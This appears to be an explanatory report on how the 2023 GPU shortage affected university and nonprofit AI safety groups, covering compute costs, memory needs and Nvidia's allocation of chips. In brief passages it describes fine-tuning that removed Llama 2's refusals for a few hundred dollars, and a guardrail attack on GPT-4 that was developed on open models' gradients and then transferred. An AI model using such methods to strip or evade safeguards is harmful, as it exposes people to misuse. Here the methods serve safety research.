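# The 2023 GPU shortage and its effect on academic and nonprofit AI safety research

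## What GPUs safety research needs and how small groups obtain them

During the 2023 GPU shortage, customers wanted far more of Nvidia's data-centre chips than the company could deliver. The shortage followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, after which companies of every size set out to build and run their own language models. Through 2023, the A100 and the newer H100 chips went first to large customers who committed early. AI safety researchers, who study how to find and prevent dangerous behaviour in AI systems, use the same chips. Some work inside the companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models and use those companies' computing power, or compute. The rest work in small safety groups, which are university labs and nonprofits that do technical safety research without access to a frontier company's compute.

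### GPUs, nodes and clusters

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. GPUs were first designed for video games, but they also suit neural networks, which consist mostly of multiplications that can run in parallel. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are now used largely to train and run AI models. A node is a server that usually holds eight of these GPUs, and a cluster is many nodes joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job or serve many users. The network matters because GPUs that share a job constantly exchange data, and the links between nodes are slower than the links inside one. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) reports that when a 40-billion-parameter model was split across two nodes with an existing method, each GPU ran at under 5% of its peak speed.

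Nvidia released the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, August 2023) put the H100 at about 2.3 times the A100's speed for training with 16-bit numbers and about 3.5 times for inference, which means running a finished model. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) supports the training figure. It estimated from timed training steps that a 6.9-billion-parameter model would take 77 days to train on eight A100s and 32 days on eight H100s, a ratio of 2.4. Nvidia's own benchmark results from 2023 go up to 3.1, which is best read as a vendor's most favorable case. The H100 that most buyers wanted has 80 GB of memory, the same as the larger version of the A100, so a model too big for that A100 won't fit on one H100 either.

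Cloud providers charge by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. A fellow at MATS, a twelve-week programme that trains people in AI safety research, notes in *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* that two GPUs for eight hours cost the same as 32 GPUs for half an hour. Both come to 16 GPU-hours, but with 32 GPUs a researcher can run several rounds of experiments in a day.

### Renting, owning and sharing

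That trick works only with on-demand rental, in which a customer rents GPUs by the hour, with no commitment, when any are free. In early 2026 the same fellow often found no full node of eight H100s available and had to search for two or fewer. Reserved capacity removes this uncertainty, but the customer signs for a fixed term and pays whether or not the GPUs are in use. Pascal describes a spectrum from renting to owning. Colocation is further along it, with the customer buying the servers and a data-centre company housing and managing them. Self-hosting is at the far end, where the owner also supplies the room, the power and the repairs. In universities the repairs often fall to graduate students. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, describes students maintaining failing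 machines and upgrading software libraries when they should be doing research.

Buying GPUs appears much cheaper than renting them. Khandelwal and colleagues compared a server with eight 80 GB A100s, which cost under $200,000 to buy, with reserving the equivalent from Amazon's cloud for five years, which cost about $650,000. That comes to at most 57 cents per GPU-hour for buying and roughly $1.86 for renting. The true gap is narrower, because the purchase price leaves out electricity, server space and staff, and smaller clouds tended to charge less than Amazon. Buying is probably still much cheaper for a group that can pay $200,000 up front and keep all eight GPUs busy for five years. A nonprofit that depends on a one-year grant may not be able to do either.

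Groups can rent or own GPUs, and in either case they can keep them private or share them. The MATS fellow's GPUs were rented and private. Stella Yu, who runs a computer vision and robotics group at the University of Michigan, told the workshop that she had looked into cloud computing and then built her own servers, so hers are owned and private. At Carnegie Mellon, more than 200 people share about 400 GPUs owned by the Language Technologies Institute and another 48 owned by a neighbouring department. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, rents a cluster of 256 A100s and lends researchers time on it without charge.

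Whether a group owns its GPUs determines how rising rental prices or an expiring contract affect it. If groups pool GPUs, the arrangement also determines who gets them when two groups want the same ones in the same week. This happens often in AI research because the field publishes through conferences, so researchers face the same deadlines. Gil and Jha report that researchers regard shared national machines with uniform queues as unreliable for this reason.

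### Which safety research needs GPUs

A good deal of safety research needs no GPUs of its own. AI companies sell access to their models through an API, which lets a program send text and receive the model's reply while the model runs on the company's hardware. John Hughes, an independent alignment researcher, describes running thousands of such requests at once. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts research methods by the access they require, and calls access to only inputs and outputs "black-box". Black-box access is enough for scoring a model on a set of test questions or for writing attacks by hand.

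Other methods need "white-box" access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, also called parameters), its activations (the intermediate values it computes on a given input) and its gradients (how its output would change if each number changed slightly). Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model arrives at its answers, reads activations and often edits them. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new data, and safety researchers use it to look for dormant harmful abilities or to test how easily safeguards come off. In one project that CAIS supported, Gade, Lermen and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning to cut the rate at which Meta's Llama 2 refused harmful instructions to below 1%. In adversarial training, a researcher searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, trains the model on them, and searches again, so the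 cost includes both the search and the training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, can cost even more. A few fellows in the MATS cohort of early 2026 spent more than $40,000 on it in three months.

Research on closed models can also use GPUs. CAIS lists among its cluster's results an automated attack that got past the guardrails of GPT-4, which outsiders could only query. An attacker can develop such an attack on an open model, with full access to its gradients, and then try it on a closed one. White-box work does need GPUs, but they can belong to someone else. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that keeps large open models loaded on shared GPUs and runs other people's experiments on the models' internals.

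Some research requires the unreleased weights of a frontier model, so outside groups can't do it however many GPUs they have. OpenAI gives this as a reason for doing much alignment work in-house, noting that research needing frontier models and significant compute is often difficult for independent researchers. The company has an interest in saying so, but the point is hard to dispute.

### The memory arithmetic

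How many GPUs a white-box project needs depends first on whether the model fits in memory. Models usually store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 2, takes up

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB.

A model whose weights take up 140 GB needs two 80 GB GPUs, which leaves 20 GB to spare. *Transformer Math*, a guide from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, adds up to 20% for the overhead of running the model, which would bring the total to as much as 168 GB, 8 GB more than two GPUs hold. Two still seem to be enough for ordinary use. A cloud executive told Pascal in 2023 that customers running models of this size needed exactly two A100s. Long inputs, or many at once, would use up the spare memory.

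Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, takes about eight times as much. The usual accounting comes from Rajbhandari and colleagues, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it. For each parameter the GPUs must hold:

- 2 bytes for the weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages kept by Adam, the standard algorithm for deciding how far to move each weight

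That makes 16 bytes, and

70 billion × 16 bytes = 1,120 GB = 14 × 80 GB.

The job needs fourteen GPUs and a node holds eight, so it takes two nodes. Even this assumes that the GPUs divide the load with no duplication. In ordinary parallel training, every GPU keeps a complete copy of the training state, and at 1,120 GB that copy is too large for any of them. *ZeRO* introduced a way to split the copy across GPUs, which adds up to 50% more traffic between them.

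Fourteen is also a minimum, because it leaves out working memory, which is mainly the activations that training must keep until it has computed the gradients. The amount depends on how much text is processed at once. In an example from Rajbhandari and colleagues, a model of only 1.5 billion parameters needed 24 GB by the 16-byte rule and another 60 GB for activations. Recomputing activations instead of storing them cut the 60 GB to 8 GB but required about a third more computation. Planning rules therefore vary considerably. DeepSpeed's *Memory Requirements*, the manual of a widely used training library, warns that with long texts working memory can equal everything else combined. NAIRR's *GPU Estimate*, from the US government's pilot scheme for sharing compute with researchers, suggests a total of 40 GB per billion parameters.

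| Job | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model, 2 bytes per parameter | 14 GB, one GPU | 140 GB, two GPUs |
| Full fine-tuning, 16 bytes, no working memory | 112 GB, two GPUs | 1,120 GB, 14 GPUs (two nodes) |
| The same, with working memory equal to the rest | 224 GB, three GPUs | 2,240 GB, 28 GPUs (four nodes) |
| The same, by NAIRR's rule | 280 GB, four GPUs | 2,800 GB, 35 GPUs (five nodes) |

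*GPUs of 80 GB each.*

Two nodes can probably handle the 70-billion-parameter job if the researcher recomputes activations and keeps the texts short. They leave 160 GB free, and Rajbhandari and colleagues put the activations of a 100-billion-parameter model, with recomputation, at around 60 GB. But the job must run across both nodes at once. In Khandelwal and colleagues' April 2024 survey of 50 academics, 41% said their institution's cluster could not run a job across several nodes.

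The difficulty mostly goes away for a model with 7 billion parameters. Every version of the job fits inside one node, and running the model takes 14 GB, which fits on a 24 GB gaming card that cost about $1,300 in 2024. This may help explain which models interpretability researchers study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those published since February 2023 worked on weak models, ones that scored under 40% on a standard multiple-choice exam. They suggest that engineering and infrastructure are part of the cause. Small models are also easier to analyze, so the figure does not isolate the effect of scarce hardware.

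Fine-tuning with LoRA takes much less memory than full fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so gradients and running averages take up almost no room. In May 2023, in the middle of the shortage, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues published *QLoRA*, which also compresses the frozen weights to four bits each. They used it to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB GPU. *ModuLoRA* (2023) reports that a model of that size needs 360 GB with full-precision LoRA and 37 GB with QLoRA, though for one short text at a time. For a 7-billion-parameter model, *AQLoRA* (2026) measured about 19 GB with 16-bit LoRA and 10 GB with QLoRA.

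A lab with one good workstation could fine-tune some of the largest open models of 2023, but it could not retrain all of a large model's weights or build one from scratch. EleutherAI's *FAQ* cautions that it is sometimes tricky to compress a model without making it worse. Dettmers and colleagues found no loss of performance on their tests, but this is less reassuring for an interpretability researcher than for someone who wants a working chatbot, since two models can score alike and differ internally.

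### Where small groups get their GPUs

University labs mostly use the GPUs their university has. Among the academics whom Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and a typical researcher could use between one and eight GPUs for days at a time. The survey spread by word of mouth and social media and covered AI researchers in general, so it is only a rough guide to safety labs. Gil and Jha describe a closer case, David Bau's interpretability lab at Northeastern University. Each member tries out methods on a workstation with one 48 GB GPU, then moves to a handful of shared university nodes with eight A100s each. For the largest experiments, they apply for time on nonprofit clusters with dozens of such nodes.

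Nonprofits and independent researchers lack the access to university computing clusters that academics may have. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety work, wrote in a 2026 call for proposals that most projects rent their compute. It gave no figures and was seeking proposals for hardware that users would own, but the claim is consistent with how other funders write their grants. In its 2025 call for technical safety research, which had a budget of roughly $40 million, Open Philanthropy offered to cover compute and API fees, among other expenses. The funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered grants ranging from quick payments for API credits to the founding costs of a new organisation.

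Some support comes as cloud credits, which are prepaid use of one company's cloud. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, and AISI can add computing and API credits to the cash. According to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that contributes to the fund, Amazon's cloud business provided up to £5 million in credits. A group cannot buy a server with credits, and can use them for GPUs only when the cloud company has some available.

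Fellowships provide compute along with stipends. MATS advertised $12,000 of compute per fellow for its twelve-week programme in summer 2026. For winter 2027, MATS (2026) offers technical fellows up to $16,000 of compute a month, which would be nearly four times as much over twelve weeks.

The remaining source is donated computing time. CAIS charges its users nothing, but it now accepts new outside applicants only if they hold an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Companies also let some academics use their internal clusters through joint projects and student internships. Those clusters have hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, far more than any campus has, but Gil and Jha note that researchers cannot always publish what they find there.

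## Why GPUs ran short and how Nvidia and the clouds chose whom to supply

### From ChatGPT to the waiting lists

The H100 was barely on the market when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Nvidia had started full production that September, according to *GPU Shortage Intensifies*, an August 2023 summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Cloud companies took until spring to offer the chip. On 21 March 2023, Nvidia (2023) named only two companies, CoreWeave and Cirrascale, that rented it to any customer. Microsoft had a private preview, Oracle had limited availability, and Amazon and Google had only said they would offer it.

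By then the largest clouds were already short of GPUs. In mid-March The Information, a technology news site, cited three unnamed employees in reporting that Microsoft was rationing GPUs among its own teams. On 7 April it reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle were all limiting what customers could rent, and that some customers had waited months. The second report is better supported because the reporters interviewed both the cloud companies and their customers. Slashdot's excerpt from it, *AI Developers Stymied by Server Shortage at AWS, Microsoft, Google*, quotes Johnny Dallas, a founder of the software company Zeet, who thought that a startup could perhaps get one server, but "there's no way they're going to get five".

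Nvidia was running two to three months behind on new orders at that point, according to EMARKETER's *Big cloud server shortage could slow generative AI's breakneck pace*. At the worst of the shortage, the delay grew to 8 to 11 months for an H100. By August, Pascal's *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, citing conversations with unnamed executives, described Microsoft and Google as effectively out of capacity for anyone who wanted hundreds of H100s or more, with Amazon close behind. Microsoft gave firmer evidence in its annual report that summer, which listed the availability of GPUs as a possible risk to investors for the first time, as Fung reported for CNN.

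### Packaging and memory

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, makes an H100 in two stages. It first prints the processors on silicon wafers. It then packages each processor, mounting it next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring and fixing the assembly to a base. The memory sits so close to the processor that data can move between them very fast. TSMC calls this kind of packaging CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

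The bottleneck was in packaging the chips. In TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), held on 20 July, chief executive C. C. Wei told analysts that the company had no trouble making wafers but very tight capacity in CoWoS, its advanced packaging process. He expected relief around the end of 2024. TSMC's results fit this explanation. AI server processors brought in only about 6% of its revenue, which had fallen 6.2% in dollars from the previous quarter. Its factories were less busy, and it expected sales for the year to drop by about 10%, so it had wafer capacity to spare, at least overall.

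In September TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told Nikkei that the company was meeting about 80% of its customers' needs and that supply would stay tight for another year and a half, as Shilov reported in *TSMC* (2023). Liu blamed a sudden threefold jump in demand for CoWoS, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023). TSMC planned to double its capacity in 2024.

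The 80% figure covers all of TSMC's packaging customers, including Nvidia's rival AMD, so it is only a rough guide to the supply of H100s. Still, it is higher than the stories from 2023 suggest. If Nvidia and the clouds had spread a shortfall of one fifth evenly, a lab that asked for five servers would have got four. Many small customers got none, which suggests that the order in which suppliers served customers mattered to them at least as much as the number of chips.

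Other companies, including ASE and Amkor, could do similar packaging but had reasons to hold back. Shilov explains that a packaging firm loses one chip if it spoils an ordinary processor, but hundreds or thousands of dollars' worth of parts if it spoils an assembly with several processors and eight stacks of memory, and its margins on the work are thin. TSMC was also unsure how long the boom would last. In July, Liu warned analysts against extrapolating from what he called a short-term frenzy, and the company was aiming to keep its 2023 capital spending near the bottom of its planned range.

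High-bandwidth memory was the other limit on GPU supply. Pascal believed that Nvidia bought all or nearly all of the newest type from one supplier, SK Hynix, because Samsung and Micron had not yet managed to raise production. Tsai and Lin reported in *SK Hynix 2024 HBM3/3E capacities completely snapped up* that by October 2023 customers had booked SK Hynix's entire 2024 output of this memory. The following May, Fortune (2024) reported that most of its 2025 output was booked too.

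Even with enough packaging and memory, Nvidia couldn't have responded quickly. Pascal wrote that an H100 took about six months from the start of production until it was ready to sell, but the figure came from a single conversation and Pascal asked readers to confirm it. If it is roughly right, a chip that TSMC began in January 2023, when ChatGPT's popularity was already obvious, would have gone on sale in July. The H100s that customers received in the spring came from production that Nvidia had planned before ChatGPT existed. Some cloud companies worsened the shortage by ordering late, according to *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage*, another DeepLearning.AI summary.

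Supply still grew fast during the shortage, but demand grew faster. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than quadrupled, from $4.28 billion in the quarter ending in April 2023 to $18.4 billion in the quarter ending in January 2024. Those figures include networking equipment and any price increases, so they overstate the growth in chip supply.

### How many H100s buyers wanted

In August 2023, Pascal produced the best-known estimate of demand by guessing how many H100s each large buyer might want and adding up the guesses.

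| Buyer | H100s wanted |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50,000 |
| Inflection, an AI startup | 22,000 |
| Meta | 25,000, or possibly 100,000 and more |
| Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, as clouds | 120,000 (30,000 each) |
| CoreWeave, Lambda and other smaller clouds | 100,000 |
| Anthropic, Helsing, Mistral and Character | 40,000 (10,000 each) |
| Total | 357,000 with the lower figure for Meta, 432,000 with 100,000 |

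Pascal put the total at about 432,000 GPUs, worth some $15 billion at $35,000 each. The individual figures add up to that total only if Meta's is 100,000, which Pascal had heard but gave only as an alternative to "maybe 25k".

Pascal admitted that the estimate also counts some GPUs twice. OpenAI rented its GPUs from Microsoft, so the same chip could appear once under OpenAI and again under Microsoft's cloud. If every AI startup in the table rented from a cloud in the table, true demand would be 320,000, or 245,000 with the lower figure for Meta. On the other hand, leaving out Chinese companies and financial firms lowers the estimate. Pascal called the numbers "total ballparks" and said they might be wildly overstated, partly because many buyers would upgrade over several years. An unnamed cloud executive found 400,000 believable. VentureBeat and DeepLearning.AI both repeated the total that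 August, but neither did its own count.

Even the lowest estimate, 245,000 H100s, exceeds what Nvidia could deliver at once. At $35,000 each, they would have cost about $8.6 billion, twice Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the three months to April.

No university or nonprofit was large enough to appear in the table. The cluster that CAIS rents for safety researchers has 256 A100s. A hundred clusters of that size would hold 25,600 GPUs, about 6% of Pascal's total. Nvidia could probably have supplied every small safety group in the world without noticeably affecting its larger customers, but it had no commercial need to because these groups needed so few GPUs.

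### How Nvidia allocated its chips

Pascal thought that Nvidia raised prices to some extent to reduce demand, but mainly chose which customers to supply. Resale prices support that view. An H100 that had originally sold for around $33,000 cost between $40,000 and $51,000 on eBay in August 2023, so some buyers would have paid Nvidia more than it was asking.

Nvidia has confirmed that it allocates chips but has not confirmed how. Most of the detail comes from Pascal, whose sources included unnamed executives and founders at the smaller GPU clouds. These executives and founders knew the process at first hand, but they also competed with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for the same chips, which may have biased what they said about how Nvidia treated those companies.

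According to Pascal, Nvidia gave each direct customer an allocation, a number of GPUs it agreed to supply. In Rev's *Nvidia Q4 2023 Earnings Conference Call Transcript* (2024), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, described a process that would produce such allocations, in which the company talked to customers, many of them longtime partners, about the clusters they were planning and how much they expected to need. University labs took no part in those conversations. They rented GPUs from a cloud provider or bought them from a server manufacturer such as Dell, so their supply came out of another company's allocation.

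A cloud provider could get more than its usual allocation of GPUs by telling Nvidia which customer would use them. In Pascal's example, Microsoft might ask for 10,000 H100s for its cloud in general, or for 10,000 specifically for Inflection. If Nvidia liked Inflection as a customer, it would supply those chips on top of Microsoft's usual allocation. Nvidia favoured well-known brands and startups with strong pedigrees.

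Other reporting supports this part of the account. In July, Gardizy (2023) reported in The Information, again from unnamed sources, that Nvidia had asked some smaller clouds who their customers were. Sumability's *In an Unusual Move, Nvidia Wants to Know Its Customers’ Customers* (2023), a digest of the same story, notes that the names would let Nvidia favor particular AI startups. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described something similar on the record in February 2024, when he told analysts that the company could often get "a twofer" by allocating chips to a cloud and bringing it a customer at the same time.

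Some research institutions benefited from Nvidia's interest in prominent users. The company's March 2023 announcement listed Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory among the first to receive its own eight-GPU H100 servers. Nvidia might want to advertise that a famous university used its servers, but a safety nonprofit with a dozen staff and a need for two nodes lacked that prominence, and its order was too small for a cloud provider to lobby Nvidia on its behalf.

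Pascal also reported, as speculation, that Nvidia preferred clouds that were not designing competing chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all designing them. CoreWeave, which had no such chip, was among the first clouds to offer H100s. Pascal estimated CoreWeave's total at 35,000 to 40,000 H100s and Google's at about 25,000, though the CoreWeave figure counted bookings and most of those chips were not yet running. VentureBeat also attributed CoreWeave's generous supply to its lack of a rival chip.

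Nvidia's investments and a dispute with Amazon may also explain its choices. Nvidia had invested in CoreWeave and went on to invest in other clouds that bought its chips, as Heeter, Clark and Palazzolo describe in *Nvidia Accelerates AI Startup Investments, Nears Deal With Cloud Provider Lambda Labs*. The Information reported in 2023 that Nvidia had asked the big clouds to lease it servers in their data centres so that it could rent those servers out itself. Microsoft, Google and Oracle agreed while they were waiting for H100s, but Amazon refused, according to one unnamed person with direct knowledge.

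Later complaints went further. Capital Brief's *Nvidia faces US DOJ probe over complaints from rivals* reports that employees of some Nvidia customers feared higher prices or smaller deliveries if their companies bought from a competitor. These fears don't prove that Nvidia punished anyone, and Huang told analysts that the company did its best to "allocate fairly". Nvidia probably did prefer clouds without rival chips, but nobody outside the company has shown how much that preference mattered.

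Nvidia's generous GPU allocations to CoreWeave and Lambda may have helped small safety groups that were free to choose their supplier, because both companies rented to small customers. Groups whose budgets consisted of Amazon or Google credits could not spend those credits at either company.

Money and commitment could outweigh every other factor in deciding who got GPUs. Pascal concluded that a buyer would get a larger allocation than others if it ordered more, paid a larger share up front and looked unlikely to default. Inflection, whose investors included Nvidia, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and planned to spend at least 95% of it on GPUs. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion using H100s as collateral. New companies training language models typically signed three-year contracts worth $10 million to $50 million with the smaller clouds.

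A nonprofit on a one-year grant could not sign a three-year contract of any size, and it would have had little collateral to offer a lender. Huang also suggested that buyers needed a data center ready for the chips, asking analysts why Nvidia should allocate them "when the data center's not ready". A university that still had to find power and cooling for a new rack would not have met that condition, even if it had the money.

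### How the clouds divided what they received

Most small groups encountered the shortage when cloud companies decided who could use the GPUs that Nvidia had delivered. Much of that capacity was under contract before it was installed. CoreWeave told VentureBeat in August 2023 that it expected $500 million in revenue that year and already had nearly $2 billion under contract for the next. Clouds liked such contracts because they had to plan their own purchases months ahead. According to *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage*, customers looking for servers in April 2023 needed to prepay or have an existing contact, and those who had committed to several years of spending found it easier to get large blocks.

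The biggest customers took large parts of a cloud provider's GPU supply. Pascal estimated, from anonymous sources, that Microsoft had between 10,000 and 40,000 H100s and that most of them served OpenAI. Nvidia's March announcement confirms only that OpenAI would use H100s on Microsoft's cloud. *The AI Boom Runs on Chips but Their Supply Trails Demand* (2023), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Mint, cites unnamed people on a similar case at Oracle. Startups that had been asking for GPUs early in 2023 suddenly learned that someone had taken much of Oracle's spare capacity, and they were told that it was Elon Musk, for his new company X.AI. Sharon Zhou, who runs the startup Lamini, said "it's about who you know" when discussing the shortage in the same article.

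The clouds' own staff needed GPUs as well. In March, Microsoft was rationing its other teams' access to GPUs because it had reserved capacity for its Bing chatbot and new Office tools. One of Pascal's anonymous contacts compared the result to queueing for a university mainframe in the 1970s. Microsoft then looked for GPUs elsewhere. It agreed to a deal with CoreWeave that CNBC reported could be worth billions of dollars over several years, and according to International Business Times, it reportedly discussed sharing servers with Oracle. A lab that left Microsoft for a smaller cloud could therefore still have to wait behind Microsoft for GPUs.

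On-demand customers got whatever capacity remained after the clouds had supplied contract holders, anchor customers and their own products. University labs and nonprofits were poorly placed to get higher priority. A New York Times report, reprinted by the Deccan Herald in August 2023, described startups and researchers as buyers who typically lacked both relationships and spending power. Startups could turn to their contacts and investors for help. George Sivulka, who runs the software company Hebbia, got customers and other contacts to argue his case with the clouds. The venture capital firm Index Ventures arranged free GPUs for its youngest companies through a deal with Oracle. Nonprofits have no venture investors, so any such help had to come from a funder or a university.

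Google said in April that it could meet nearly all customer demand for its own AI chips, called TPUs. But software written for Nvidia's GPUs does not run on TPUs without changes, and a small group would have had to spend research time adapting it.

### Hoarding and Nvidia's reply

Fear of the shortage made it worse. Companies that expected to wait many months for GPUs, and perhaps to receive only some of them, had good reason to order early and order extra. Those orders lengthened the queue, which gave other companies reason to do the same. Companies also had reason to keep idle chips, because they might not get them back. One cloud executive suggested to Pascal that companies had begun to treat GPUs as a defence against competitors, which gave them another motive to hoard.

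The executive is anonymous and was guessing, but there is other evidence of the behaviour. *Nvidia Chip Shortages Leave AI Startups Scrambling for Computing Power*, a Wired report from August 2023, repeats an earlier claim that Microsoft had offered refunds to customers who were not using GPUs they had reserved. Microsoft declined to comment. On TSMC's July call, Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan asked how the company could tell whether demand was real when customers were booking so aggressively. Liu would not extrapolate from the short-term surge, but he called the long-term shift towards AI processors in data centres "a sure thing". Robison (2024), in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*, argued that Huang had to persuade customers that Nvidia was fair because those who doubted it might order more than they needed. When supply improved in early 2024, some companies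 began selling H100s they had no use for.

Small groups could hardly take part in this. Grants usually pay for a particular project, and a lab that spent its budget on idle GPUs would have had no research to report.

Nvidia disputed that there was a shortage. Charlie Boyle, who ran the company's DGX server business, told VentureBeat in August 2023 that Nvidia was "building plenty". He said cloud providers had no GPUs to offer largely because they had already sold their capacity to other customers. He attributed the so-called GPU shortage to a backlog in some component on the board, and expected the talk to fade as people recognised that "somebody did bad planning".

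Boyle was defending his employer, and his answer partly conceded that GPUs were short. If a missing component keeps a GPU from being finished, the buyer still doesn't have a GPU, and TSMC said publicly that it could not meet all its orders. But Boyle was right that much of the capacity buyers couldn't get existed and already belonged to someone.

A lab that needed a node immediately could not get one whether the chips did not exist or were already reserved, but the difference affected what it could do next. If the chips had not existed, it could only have waited for TSMC to make more. Because many did exist under contract, a small buyer could get some if a customer gave up a reservation or if someone larger made the commitment and shared the chips out. Two San Francisco founders, Evan Conrad and Alex Gajewski, tried the second approach that summer. After hundreds of emails to clouds, manufacturers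 and brokers, they announced that they had secured 512 H100s to rent out in small amounts. Hundreds of people wrote to them, including graduate students and research organisations. "Bad planning" is still a harsh description of a small lab's position, because a lab could have foreseen the whole shortage and lacked the money to reserve anything.

Gennady Pekhimenko, the head of CentML, raised a different objection in The Information in 2023. He argued that startups had enough chips but used them inefficiently. His company sold software to fix that problem, and his advice applies mainly to groups that already have GPUs.

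### The easing of early 2024

By late February 2024 the wait for an H100 had fallen from 8–11 months to 3–4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them*, which draws on The Information. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024) takes the same figures from Tom's Hardware, so both reports rest on one source. The drop was consistent with Nvidia's call with analysts on 21 February, in which Kress said that the supply of H100-generation products was improving and an analyst remarked that lead times had come down quite a bit.

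The shortage eased sooner than TSMC executives had predicted in July and September 2023, when they expected packaging to stay tight until the end of 2024 or early 2025. Extra production explains part of the difference, and a decline in hoarding probably explains some of the rest. When waits shorten, customers have less reason to hold spare GPUs, and the ones they release shorten waits further. Tom's Hardware reported that some companies were cutting orders as well as reselling chips, since unused GPUs were expensive to keep. Amazon had also begun to let customers book GPUs in advance for short periods.

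Small buyers stood to gain the most. Companies training large language models still waited months for big clusters, and H100 prices had not dropped. Huang expected demand to exceed supply for the rest of 2024, and Kress warned that Nvidia's next generation of chips would be scarce from the start. A group that wanted one or two nodes of H100s for a few weeks was no longer competing for the scarcest product, at least until GPUs ran short again in 2026. Goldman (2026) found that even Nvidia's own researchers were going without GPUs in that later shortage.

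## What a small customer was offered: waitlists, minimum terms and prices

### Quotas, previews and waitlists

In June 2023 a researcher who wanted a single A100 could often rent one within minutes. *A100 GPU Cloud Availability and Pricing*, a survey of ten clouds from that month, found four smaller ones (Lambda, FluidStack, RunPod and Vast.ai) that required only an account. Stocks were low, though. On 16 June Lambda had some full nodes of 80 GB A100s but no single ones, and Vast.ai had only three 80 GB cards that were both reliable and under $2 an hour. New customers could rent up to eight A100s from RunPod before they had to ask for more, and FluidStack allowed the surveyor 25.

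The large cloud providers required more paperwork. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rented A100s only in nodes of eight, and customers needed a quota, which limited how many GPUs an account could run at once. AWS approved small increases automatically but reviewed larger ones, and it could refuse them or grant them only in part. Google sent customers to a sales representative, who asked how many machines they needed, how soon and for what. An approved quota did not reserve any GPUs, so a customer could still request a node and get an error because none was free.

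The large clouds also charged more. An A100 cost $3.40 to $4.10 an hour at Google, Microsoft and AWS, and $1.10 to $2.33 at the smaller clouds. A dollar of Amazon credit bought about a quarter as much computing as a dollar in cash did at Lambda.

H100s were harder to get. Several clouds first offered them through previews, in which selected customers use a product before its general release. Google announced a private preview on 10 May, according to Pascal's *Nvidia H100 GPUs*. In August, *Inside the hunt for AI chips*, a column in The Verge, reported that Google's general release was about two months away. *H100 GPU Cloud Availability and Pricing*, a companion to the A100 survey, found H100s for immediate rental at Lambda and apparently at FluidStack. CoreWeave, RunPod, Microsoft and Oracle required an application first, and the other four clouds surveyed had no H100s.

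Cloud providers put customers they could not serve on waitlists, the longest of which approached a year, according to a New York Times report that the Deccan Herald reprinted in August. Before the shortage, George Sivulka of Hebbia had simply asked a cloud provider for more servers. By that summer, the same contacts either did not reply or offered a place on a four-month list. For smaller projects, Hebbia's engineers used a server of less efficient GPUs that they kept in an office closet. An investor at Index Ventures had seen startups face waits of up to nine months. The reporter interviewed these people because they were having trouble, so their accounts are better evidence of how bad the waits could get than of a typical wait.

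### Minimum sizes and terms

The same report describes Eric Jonas, who had left a teaching job at the University of Chicago in June to start a drug-discovery company. Jonas needed 64 GPUs for six hours at a time. Each run would have used 384 GPU-hours and cost about $920 at the $2.40 an hour that Lambda advertised for a single H100. He could not find the GPUs anywhere, saying "There is literally no capacity." Sixty-four GPUs is the equivalent of eight nodes, and clouds sold that quantity mainly as reserved capacity.

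When Lambda first put H100s on its cloud in 2023, a customer could rent one by the second with no commitment, but a networked cluster required a contract of at least three years. Later that year Lambda added full nodes of eight H100s on demand, at $2.59 per GPU-hour. Its networked clusters cost less, at $1.89 per GPU-hour, but the smallest had 64 GPUs.

A two-node job needed more than the eight GPUs in a single node but far fewer than the 64 in a cluster. Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model is one such job, because it takes at least fourteen 80 GB GPUs. Renting two separate nodes on demand would not have solved the problem, because Lambda sold the fast network between nodes as part of a cluster. A researcher could use a method such as QLoRA, which fits on one node, or pick a smaller model. Otherwise, the researcher needed the same product as the startups. A cloud executive told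 Pascal that every customer who wanted to train across several nodes was asking for A100s or H100s with InfiniBand, a type of fast network.

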